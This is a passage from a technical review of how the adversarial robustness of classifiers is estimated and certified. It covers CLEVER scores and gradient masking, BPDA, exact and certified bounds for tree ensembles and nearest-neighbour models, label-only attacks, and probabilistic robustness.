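Ramps this narrow are also hard to build. With c = 255 and φ = 10⁻¹⁰, each ramp is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ wide, while neighbouring single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Nearly all the ramps in that range would fall between two numbers, so the program would compute a staircase instead. Double precision could represent the ramps. The ramp version disproves any general claim that CLEVER gives a lower bound for Lipschitz functions, but the plain staircase is the more practical threat because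 it needs no tuning, although it lies outside CLEVER's assumptions.

### Rounding errors and saturated units

Goodfellow also argued that CLEVER's assumptions can never hold on a real computer. Computers store numbers with a finite number of bits, so an output can change only in jumps, and a function that jumps isn't Lipschitz continuous. On the page for the released code, huanzhang12 calls this argument incorrect, because software can compute gradients by automatic differentiation.

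The objection is correct that a program's output moves in tiny jumps, but the reply is also correct that automatic differentiation doesn't measure those jumps. It applies the calculus rule for each operation and combines the results, so for x² it returns 2x even though the computed value of x² is rounded. Ordinary rounding errors therefore don't set the gradients to zero.

Weng and colleagues suggest that Goodfellow's concern applies to the black-box setting, where a user sees only the network's outputs and has to estimate gradients from the differences between them. That addresses rounding errors but not the staircase, because the exact derivative of a deliberate rounding step is zero, and some software returns no gradient at all.

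Goodfellow's more specific example is a saturated sigmoid unit. A sigmoid unit outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 20 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In single precision σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so a program using this formula computes the slope as 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the unit has very large weights, it is saturated almost everywhere and switches from 0 to 1 within a narrow band, much like one of the ramps. Goodfellow notes that Brendel and Bethge found in 2017 that saturation interfered with attack-based tests.

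Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER works on the logits, so a saturated softmax at the output can't affect it. Their original experiments support this for defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the softmax. On MNIST, the average untargeted ℓ2 score was 0.865 for a distilled network and 0.721 for the same architecture without distillation. The corresponding Carlini-Wagner distances were 1.548 and 1.500. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.130 and 0.072, and the distances were 0.285 and 0.195. Distillation raised the scores proportionally more than the distances, but the scores stayed far below the cap of 5.

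Using logits doesn't help with sigmoid units inside the network, which Goodfellow's example also covers. Weng and colleagues add that sampling many random points is likely to take CLEVER outside a small region of masked gradients around the input. This is reasonable if the masking is local, but the staircase masks the gradient throughout the ball. They also say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but a user needs to find out whether it has failed.

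### Replacing the staircase's gradient

For the staircase itself, Weng and colleagues borrowed a technique from the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Its name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). An attacker runs the input through the real network, including the rounding step h. When computing the gradient, the attacker treats h as if it were the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has slope 1. The justification is that h(x) is close to x. The result is the gradient of the original network at the rounded input:

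∇f(x) ≈ ∇g evaluated at h(x).

To use this in CLEVER, one samples a point, rounds it and computes the norm of the gradient of g at the rounded point. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. In the ellipse model with c = 10 and R = 1, the score without the repair is 1, which is above the Δmin of 0.9. With the repair, the largest gradient norm is about 2.02 and the score is about 0.50, which is below Δmin, so the repair works in this case.

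It requires access to the network's internals and knowledge of where the rounding happens. Weng and colleagues accept this requirement because they intend CLEVER for designers who know how their own network processes its input.

They tested the repair on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen validation images, skipping any that the network misclassified. They used 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One version of the network reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower five bits to zero. Another compressed the image as a JPEG at quality 75, which rounds the strengths of the patterns that make up each small block. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores and, in the last column, the average Carlini-Wagner distance for the same images.

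| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit input | JPEG | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the network more robust, since the scores don't noticeably increase. The false high scores are absent. But huanzhang12 tells users to expect "roughly the same" score with a transformation, and these scores fell by 19% to 28%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The network may have smaller margins on degraded images, but the paper doesn't report margins and gradients separately.

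The experiment also can't show whether the repaired scores lie below Δmin. Weng and colleagues give only one attack distance per target class, so at least two of the three versions of the network have no attack result of their own. Even if each version had one, a score below the attack distance could still be above Δmin.

### Why the repaired score isn't a bound

Errors in an approximate gradient matter much less in an attack than in CLEVER. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* acknowledges that BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong and that attacks often need more steps as a result. But the attacker can run the finished example through the real network, and if the label changes, its distance from the original input is a valid upper bound, however poor the gradients were. CLEVER calculates its score directly from the size of the gradient, so an error in the gradient carries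 over to the score, and CLEVER has no similar check to catch it.

The identity is a good replacement only if a small change to the input causes a similar change after rounding, which isn't true near the edge of a step. For example, suppose a one-dimensional model rounds its input down to a multiple of 0.125, giving z, and has the margin 10(z − 0.4). An input of 0.501 rounds to 0.5 and has a margin of 1. BPDA gives a gradient of 10, so the repaired score is 0.1. But lowering the input by just over 0.001 makes it round to 0.375, where the margin is −0.25 and the prediction changes, so the score is about 100 times Δmin. An input of 0.62 also rounds to 0.5 and gets the same score, although its Δmin is 0.12.

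The 3-bit DenseNet has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its steps are 32/255 wide, or about 0.125. If the lower bits of an image are evenly distributed, about one entry in 32, or roughly 4,700 entries, lies exactly on an edge. Darkening all of them by one 8-bit level is a change of ℓ2 norm 0.27, but rounding increases the norm to 8.6. An attacker could choose whichever of these entries do the most damage. If the input may take any real value, as CLEVER's sampling assumes, even smaller changes would have the same effect. Rounding also removes many changes, so its overall effect depends on how close the important pixels are to an edge.

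No choice of L can fix this, because the modified margin is still discontinuous. The repaired score uses gradients at rounded points to estimate a bound for the network without rounding. The score may be useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't estimate a lower bound for the network with rounding.

Rounding inside a network can enlarge perturbations too. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) studied networks that round the outputs of their layers to save computation. Rounding shrank small perturbations, but perturbations often grow as they pass through the layers, and once they were big enough, rounding enlarged them further. Using fewer bits made this worse.

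The repair can also make a score too low, because rounding sometimes makes a network more robust. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, rounded every MNIST pixel to pure black or pure white. For a network with standard training, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 rose from 0% to 75%. They attacked the rounded network with BPDA, so the 75% is an upper bound, but they also developed a certificate that proves a lower bound on accuracy for simple datasets such as MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 doesn't move them past the midpoint. BPDA with the identity treats that change as if it passed through the rounding intact, so the repaired score would not reflect the protection.

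On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller. With eight levels per colour (3 bits), robust accuracy at 2/255 rose from 4.2% to 9.1% for a network with standard training, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.0% to 83.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how pixel values cluster. Photographs contain values across the whole range, so keeping the image recognisable takes many closely spaced levels, and many pixels then lie near a boundary between levels. The statement by huanzhang12 that input transformations don't increase a model's intrinsic robustness therefore roughly fits the CIFAR-10 results but not the MNIST ones.

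The rounding step has no single correct replacement. Instead of the identity, Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of the permitted levels, with nearer levels weighted more heavily. For two levels, 0 and 1, this average is a sigmoid curve. At the setting they used for MNIST, its slope is 5 at mid-grey and about 0.0009 at pure black or white, while the identity has slope 1 everywhere. Either replacement could lead an attack to a valid adversarial example, but in CLEVER the two could give quite different estimates of L and so different scores for the same network. Making the curve follow the rounding step more closely doesn't resolve this, because it also flattens the curve between the jumps and brings back the original problem.

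### Masking that nobody has noticed

To use BPDA, the evaluator has to know which layer masks the gradient and design a replacement for it. The identity function can't always be the replacement. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. The output has a different shape from the input, so the attack needed a custom replacement made of clipped ramps.

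Goodfellow's last objection was that CLEVER gives no warning when a network violates the method's assumptions. A user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked. The CLEVER function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, returns one number and no information about the gradients.

A pure staircase is easy to catch if the user looks at the samples, because every gradient is zero and every score equals the cap. Partial masking is harder to spot. Suppose a network mixes rounded and unrounded inputs, so that its margin is g(0.9·h(x) + 0.1·x) with c = 255. This network gives every 8-bit image the same label as the original. But only the unrounded part contributes to the gradient, so every sampled norm is about a tenth of what it was. Rescaling the norms doesn't change how well the reverse Weibull distribution fits them, but it makes the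 score about ten times as high. DenseNet-121's average runner-up score of 0.142 would become 1.42, about seven times the distance at which the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the original network.

Comparing the margin at two points in the ball would expose the problem in this example. If the margin changes faster between them than the estimated L allows, the estimate is too low. Here, moving the input a short way in the direction of the gradient, but far enough to cross several steps, changes the margin by about ten times the amount predicted from the gradient. The test can still miss a steep region elsewhere in the ball.

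*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs of masking. Random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, attacks that don't use gradients may do better than those that do, or an attack may fail even with no limit on the size of the change. These signs all come from searching for adversarial examples, so using them to check a CLEVER score gives up some of the score's independence from attacks.

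*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposed measuring gradient masking directly, as a matter of degree. Usually, an evaluator who suspects masking has to design an attack strong enough to find what the standard attacks miss, a process the paper describes as slow and often far from obvious.

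## Trees, nearest neighbours and classifiers that return only labels

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and returns the label stored at the leaf the input reaches. Most small changes leave the input in the same leaf, so, as with Goodfellow's staircase, CLEVER would give every input the maximum score R and couldn't be used to rank two trees. The fix for rounding doesn't work for trees because it needs a differentiable network behind the rounding step. But the structure of a tree makes it possible to compute Δmin itself.

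### The nearest box

Each test on the path to a leaf limits one feature to one side of a threshold. Together the tests give an interval for every feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses these boxes to find Δmin for a single tree.

Suppose a tree with two features assigns label B if x₁ is above 0.5. Otherwise, it assigns B if x₂ is at most 0.6 and A if x₂ is higher. The input (0.3, 0.7) gets label A. To enter the first B box, x₁ has to rise by slightly more than 0.2, and to enter the second, x₂ has to fall by 0.1. So Δmin is 0.1 in ℓ∞, but an attack that moves only x₁ would report about 0.2.

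In general, the required shift for each feature is zero if its value is already inside the box's interval, and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. The norm of these shifts is the distance to the box, and Δmin is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different label.

The norm can change which box is nearest. Suppose we cut a third box, labelled C, out of the A region where x₁ is above 0.38 and x₂ is above 0.78. To reach it, both features must rise by 0.08. In ℓ∞ the C box is the nearest, at a distance of 0.08. In ℓ2 it is about 0.113 away, so the B box, at 0.1, is nearer.

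A single pass through the tree can keep track of the distances, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes. Attacks and estimates are therefore unnecessary for one tree.

### Many trees at once

Few people rely on a single tree. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and gradient-boosted models, such as XGBoost models, add up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The combined output is still constant on boxes, since the overlap of several boxes is a box, but there can be far more boxes. With 200 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to choose one leaf per tree, although in many of these combinations the leaves' boxes don't all overlap.

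Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding Δmin for tree ensembles is NP-complete and wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Its variables record which side of each threshold the input is on, and a solver looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The answer is exact, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

A certified lower bound takes less work. The simplest method is to find the worst leaf that each tree could reach within a distance ε and add up their outputs. If the total still favours the original class, no change of that size can alter the label. The bound is loose when the worst leaves can't occur together. For example, suppose a single feature has value 0.5 and may change by up to 0.2. One tree contributes −1 if the feature is at most 0.4 and 2 otherwise. Another contributes −1 if it is above 0.6 and 2 otherwise. The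 two worst cases add up to −2, so the bound can't rule out a change of label. But the feature can't be at most 0.4 and above 0.6 at once, so the true minimum is 1 and the label can't change.

Chen and colleagues account for these overlaps with a graph that has a node for every leaf within reach and a link between any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, which is not true of discs, so checking pairs is enough to tell whether an input could reach a given combination of leaves. Their algorithm works out the combinations exactly within small groups of trees, adds the worst case from each group, and then merges groups to tighten the bound. The user can stop at any stage and still have a valid lower bound.

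For a boosted MNIST model with 200 trees, trained to be robust, the algorithm proved that 78% of the test images were both correctly classified and safe from any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

Later methods have improved on such bounds, but a tighter bound on a model's output doesn't always increase the certified distance. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) compared its method, Veritas, with Merge on a 50-tree MNIST model. Each method used a ten-step binary search to find the largest distance it could certify. Veritas gave a tighter output bound in all 12,600 calculations, but this changed the search, and so improved the certified distance, in only 15.5% of cases. The search uses only the sign of the bound at each step, so a tighter bound with the same sign makes no difference.

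For some ensembles, the worst change to an input is easy to find exactly. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) studies sums of stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one feature, and an ℓ∞ limit lets every feature move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the worst change can be found one feature at a time.

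For instance, suppose one stump contributes 2 when x₁ is at most 0.5 and −0.5 otherwise, and another contributes 1 when x₂ is above 0.6 and −1.5 otherwise. At (0.3, 0.7) the sum is 3. Moving either feature across its threshold reduces the sum to 0.5, so only moving both makes it negative, at −2. The ℓ∞ distance is the larger of the two shifts, 0.2. In ℓ2 the features share one perturbation budget, so they can no longer be treated separately.

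For T stumps, checking one input at a given ε takes time proportional to T log T, mostly to sort the thresholds. For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the simple bound above, which adds up the worst leaf from each tree, and train the model to optimise it. Their models had a robust accuracy of at least 87.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both in ℓ∞. The simple bound can be good enough when the model is trained to optimise it, even though it may be uninformative for an ensemble trained in the usual way.

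### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Each training example has a cell containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other example. These cells have flat sides, so finding the point in a cell closest to a given input is a convex problem. Yang and colleagues solve this problem for every cell whose label differs from the input's and keep the smallest distance, which is Δmin.

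Finding the smallest change that alters a nearest-neighbour classifier's label can require checking more than the closest training example with a different label, because another example's cell may be closer to the input. Suppose there is an A example at (0, 0), B examples at (1, 1.5) and (2.6, 0), and an input at (1, 0). The first B example is closer to the input, at a distance of 1.5 rather than 1.6, but its cell is about 0.347 away. The second B example's cell is only 0.3 away, at (1.3, 0).

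A classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour has n cells for n training examples, each with at most n − 1 sides, so the exact method is practical. A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest neighbours may have a cell for every set of k examples. For 1,000 examples and k = 3, that is about 166 million cells with up to 2,991 sides each.

For such cases, Yang and colleagues take a fixed number of nearby training examples whose labels differ from the prediction, and solve the convex problem only for the cells that contain them. This approximation gives an upper bound, as any attack does. In the example above, a search limited to one cell would return 0.347 instead of 0.3.

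### Attacks that see only the output

All of these exact and certified methods require knowledge of the classifier's internal structure, but a user of a commercial service may see only the label it returns. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) developed the Boundary Attack for this situation in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*.

The attack starts from an image that already has a different label from the original, such as one made of random pixels, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label different. At each step, it first makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still different, it takes a small step towards the original and checks the label again. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should keep the label different. The attack shortens these moves when far fewer than half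 succeed, and it stops when even tiny steps towards the original fail.

Restricting an attack to labels weakened it surprisingly little on neural networks. Brendel and colleagues report median squared ℓ2 distances, and the comparisons here use their square roots. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's typical distance was about 28% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly smaller than that of either Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool, and on three ImageNet networks it was 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's.

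Tree ensembles are much harder for attacks of this kind. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared several attacks with the exact integer program on a boosted MNIST model with 200 trees for each of the ten classes. The table gives each attack's ℓ∞ distance as a multiple of the exact distance.

| Method | What it uses | Distance relative to exact | Seconds per image |
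|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Full structure | 1 | 375 |
| LT-Attack | Full structure | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | Outputs | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | Labels | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Even the best attack's estimate was twice the true distance. By comparison, Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks came within about 4% of the true distance on average for small neural networks.

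The corners of the boxes cause much of the difficulty. Suppose a model gives the input (0.3, 0.7) the label A and switches to B in two regions, the first where x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.6, and the second where x₁ is above 0.35 and x₂ is at most 0.55. The corner of the first region is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.224 from the input, and moving either feature back towards the input from there restores the label A. The corner of the second region is only 0.158 away, but to follow the boundary there, a search would first have to lower x₂, which increases the distance, so an attack that accepts only improvements gets stuck at the first corner.

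Zhang and colleagues' LT-Attack moves from box to box instead. At each step it checks every box it could reach by changing the leaf in one tree, and moves to the one closest to the original input that still has a different label. It can limit the search to trees whose thresholds touch the current point, since changing the leaf in any other tree cannot give a closer box. On a boosted MNIST model, its average ℓ2 distance was 0.108, compared with 0.229 for a version that changed one feature at a time. A slower version, which tried to move into every leaf of every tree, reached 0.081, so LT-Attack also gets stuck, though less often than the one-feature version.

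### An XGBoost model that looked robust

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a much larger error when they attacked tree ensembles on four cybersecurity datasets. They summarise each result with a "Robustness Index", the average accuracy under attack over a range of perturbation sizes:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

This measure is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve divided by the width of the curve's perturbation range. Perturbations were measured in the ℓ∞ norm after every feature was scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε_max was set to 0.3.

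An earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), introduced the index and called it a "model-agnostic proxy for adversarial stability". The formula applies to any classifier, but the accuracies in it come from an attack, so the index is only as good as the attack. The paper also links smaller gradients to greater robustness, which would make every decision tree perfectly robust, because a tree's gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

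The table gives the index for XGBoost under three attacks. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

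ZOO sees the model's scores and estimates the gradient from them. It changes one feature slightly, notes how much the loss changes, and repeats this for every feature. Inside a leaf the loss doesn't change at all, so ZOO has almost nothing to guide it and its steps are little better than random. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, makes larger random changes, so it can cross into another leaf. HopSkipJump sees only labels, yet its index was below ZOO's on all four datasets. (It ran on 120 examples and the other two on 300, so small differences between them mean little.)

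ZOO didn't fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data it made 980 queries for each perturbation size, while Square made 150. Rajhans and Khawarev increased ZOO's refinement steps from 20 to 200, and the XGBoost index on that dataset didn't change. Over five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square there averaged 0.575, with a standard deviation of only 0.029. The paper's discussion gives ZOO's range on XGBoost as 0.97–0.99 across all four datasets, but its results include 0.886 for UNSW-NB15, where ZOO partly worked.

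The choice of attack also reversed the ranking of two models on the phishing data. Under ZOO, a random forest scored 0.915 and XGBoost 0.980. Under Square, the random forest scored 0.793 and XGBoost 0.362.

Square's figure is only an upper bound on the index for the 300 examples tested, though Rajhans and Khawarev treat it as the model's genuine vulnerability. They also describe earlier certification work as aimed at differentiable models, overlooking the certified bounds for trees that Chen and colleagues and Andriushchenko and Hein published in 2019. Such a bound would have given a lower limit on the index.

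The meaning of these perturbations is also unclear for the phishing dataset, where most features take only two or three values. If half of all addresses have some feature, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, its standard deviation is 0.5, and a change of 0.3 standard deviations can turn 1 into 0.85, which no real address has. Allowing only values that real addresses can have would make Δmin larger, perhaps much larger.

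### How often random noise changes the label

Sampling also works with a classifier that returns only labels. One adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the prediction changes. The probability that the prediction stays correct is called probabilistic robustness, and it depends on the input and on the size and distribution of the noise.

Unlike an attack, this procedure has a known margin of error. If 20 of 1,000 independent trials change the prediction, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. If none of n trials change it, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a failure rate of p gives a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials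 without a failure.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured probabilistic robustness for 229 neural networks on seven image datasets. The table shows four ways of training a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each entry of an image by a uniformly random amount up to the stated size. The two noise columns include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

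| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 48.99% |

The standard network almost always keeps the right label under small random noise, but never under AutoAttack's changes. Training with random noise helps against noise but not against AutoAttack, while adversarial training helps against both. From results like these, Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that separate training methods for it may have little practical use.

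That conclusion depends partly on leaving out misclassified images. If they count as failures, the standard network is right about 92.6% of the time under noise of 0.03, and the PGD-trained network about 83.5%. At 0.12 the PGD-trained network does better, at about 80% compared with about 45% for the standard one. For a camera with a little sensor noise and no attacker, the standard network would be the better choice.

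### Why rare failures don't mean a distant boundary

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, and the failure rate under realistic noise measures that risk directly. The failure rate doesn't measure Δmin, because random noise in many dimensions almost never points towards the boundary.

If a flat boundary lies at distance m from a CIFAR-10 image, noise of length 10m in a random direction crosses it only if the noise's component directly towards the boundary is longer than m, a tenth of the total length. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this component has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018, of the total length. Crossing therefore requires a component about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, which happens roughly once in 10⁸ trials. A tester who ran a million trials would almost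 certainly see no failures, and could correctly report a failure rate below three in a million for noise ten times as long as Δmin.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. They define the noise radius as the greatest length at which random noise changes the label with at most a given probability. They show that the ratio of this radius to Δmin grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a probability of 1% and 3,072 dimensions, their formulas put the ratio between about 17 and 38. The calculation for a flat boundary gives about 24.

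They also measured both distances for classifiers that tell handwritten fours from fives, after scaling each image to a length of 1. For a linear classifier, the average noise radius was 0.97 and the average adversarial distance 0.08, a ratio of about 12. This is also what the flat-boundary calculation gives for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. For polynomial classifiers of degree two and three, the ratios were about 11 and 10. (The adversarial distances come from an attack, so the true ratios may be higher.)

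The ratio of the noise radius to Δmin depends on the shape of the boundary, so despite the regular ratios above, dividing the noise radius by 12 does not reliably estimate Δmin. If a model predicts A inside a ball of radius m around the input and B everywhere outside it, any noise longer than m changes the label, and the ratio is 1. Fawzi and colleagues found the opposite extreme with the RBF-SVM, another type of classifier, which often gave one class only small pockets of the input space and the other class the rest. For inputs in the larger region, the noise radius could be infinite even though an attack could reach a pocket nearby, so they left the RBF-SVM's noise radius out of their results.

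## CLEVER scores, attack distances and proven bounds compared

If a CLEVER score were a lower bound on Δmin, no attack could find an adversarial example closer to the input than the score. Weng and colleagues compared scores with attack distances in January 2018, and on some images the attack found a closer example. An attack can thus show that a score is too high, but it can't show how far a low score lies below Δmin. That requires exact distances, or at least certified lower bounds.

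### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks. Three were the ImageNet classifiers Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. The other eight were four types of network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10:

- MLP, a fully connected network with one hidden layer
- CNN, a seven-layer convolutional network
- the same CNN with defensive distillation
- the same CNN with bounded ReLU units, whose output stops rising once it reaches a set limit.

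They used two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which searches for a small ℓ∞ change by repeatedly moving each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They ran I-FGSM with eight size limits between 0.01 and 1 and kept the smallest distance for each image. Both attacks succeeded on every image except the misclassified ones, which were skipped. They then computed CLEVER for the same images and target classes, so every score has a matching upper bound.

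The table gives the untargeted averages, from 100 test images per dataset.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 | I-FGSM, ℓ∞ | CLEVER, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| MNIST CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10 MLP | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
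| CIFAR-10 CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

All the average CLEVER scores are below the attack distances. For the MNIST CNN, the ℓ2 score is about half the distance, and the ℓ∞ score is about a fifth.

CLEVER scores and attack distances don't always rank networks in the same order, although Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER matches the robustness that attacks indicate. Among the MNIST networks, the plain CNN is the second most robust by Carlini-Wagner distance but the least robust by CLEVER. Adding bounded ReLU units to it raised the ℓ2 CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that the defence works, but lowered the attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337.

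### Scores above the attack distance

The targeted tests used 500 images from each of the two smaller datasets and three target classes per image: the second most likely class, a random class and the least likely class. In five cases, the average ℓ2 CLEVER score was higher than the average Carlini-Wagner distance.

| Network | Target class | Average CLEVER score | Average Carlini-Wagner distance |
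|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 MLP | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| MNIST MLP | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |

Both averages cover the same images, so each row must include at least one image whose score is above its attack distance. The score can't be a lower bound for that image, which shows that CLEVER scores come with no guarantee. The first-order theorem still holds if L is the true largest gradient norm in the ball, so the estimate of L must have been too low for that image.

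The bounded-ReLU network has the largest scores, and its samples fitted the reverse Weibull distribution worst. A bounded ReLU is flat at both ends of its range, so at random points far from the image, many units may contribute nothing to the gradient. For the least likely class, the bounded units raised the CNN's average score from 1.257 to 3.312, but the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. The apparent benefit of this defence on MNIST is therefore probably an error in the score.

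No average untargeted score exceeds the attack distance, even for these networks. An untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted scores, so an overestimate for one class has no effect when another class has a lower score.

Averages can also hide errors on single images. For Inception-v3, the average ℓ2 score was below the average attack distance for all three targets (for example, 0.524 against 0.628 for the least likely class). But the score exceeded the distance on 25% of images for the least likely class, 23% for the random class and 15% for the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, this happened on 0% to 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

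These percentages count a score as an error only if it exceeds the attack distance. If Δmin is 1, the score 1.5 and the attack distance 2, the score is too high but passes the test. A weaker attack therefore makes CLEVER look better. I-FGSM isn't designed for ℓ2, and its average ℓ2 distances on Inception-v3 were above 2. None of the same scores exceeded the I-FGSM distances.

In ℓ∞, no ImageNet score was above either attack's distance, but this is weak evidence that the scores were accurate. They averaged between 0.001 and 0.003, several times below the attack distances, so even a large overestimate could have gone unnoticed. Some of the gap for I-FGSM also comes from its settings, since its smallest limit was 0.01 and its averages on these networks were between 0.010 and 0.015. On MobileNet, with the runner-up class as the target, Carlini-Wagner found changes averaging only 0.006.

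### The SLOPE baseline

Weng and colleagues also tested Wood and Zhang's older method, which measures slopes between pairs of random points, under the name SLOPE. Its scores were far too high. On the CIFAR-10 CNN, the average ℓ2 score for the runner-up class was 2.195, almost 12 times the Carlini-Wagner distance of 0.188. On the MNIST bounded-ReLU network, the average for the least likely class was 52. Some ℓ∞ scores were above 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance between two images.

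A linear margin shows why this happens. Its slope between two points is the part of the gradient along the line joining them. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, this part is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length for a random line, because 28 is the square root of 784. Even for the steepest of 1,024 random lines, it is only about 12%. The estimate of L is then about 8.5 times too low, which makes the score about 8.5 times too high. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a factor of about 17.

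The measured scores fit this explanation well. SLOPE's average ℓ2 scores were about 8 times CLEVER's on the MNIST CNN and 17 to 18 times CLEVER's on the CIFAR-10 CNN. CLEVER avoids this error because it uses the full length of the gradient at each point.

### What a gap can mean

Suppose that an attack returns a distance well above the CLEVER score. If we ignore the cap at R, the ratio of the two is a product of three factors:

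attack distance / score = (attack distance / Δmin) × (Δmin / B) × (B / score),

where B is the first-order bound with the true L. The first factor measures how far the attack overshoots. The second measures how loose the bound is. Neither can be below 1. The third is the estimated L divided by the true L, and it can be above or below 1.

In the ellipse model at the origin, Δmin is 1, and B is 0.1 when R = 5. If an attack gets stuck at the far end of the ellipse, it returns a distance of 2. Even if CLEVER estimates L perfectly, its score equals B, so the attack distance is 20 times the score. A perfect attack would reduce the ratio only to 10, because Δmin is itself 10 times B.

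A small gap can also be misleading. If CLEVER estimated L as 0.55 in this example instead of 10, the score would be about 1.8, just below the attack's 2, but both numbers would be nearly twice Δmin.

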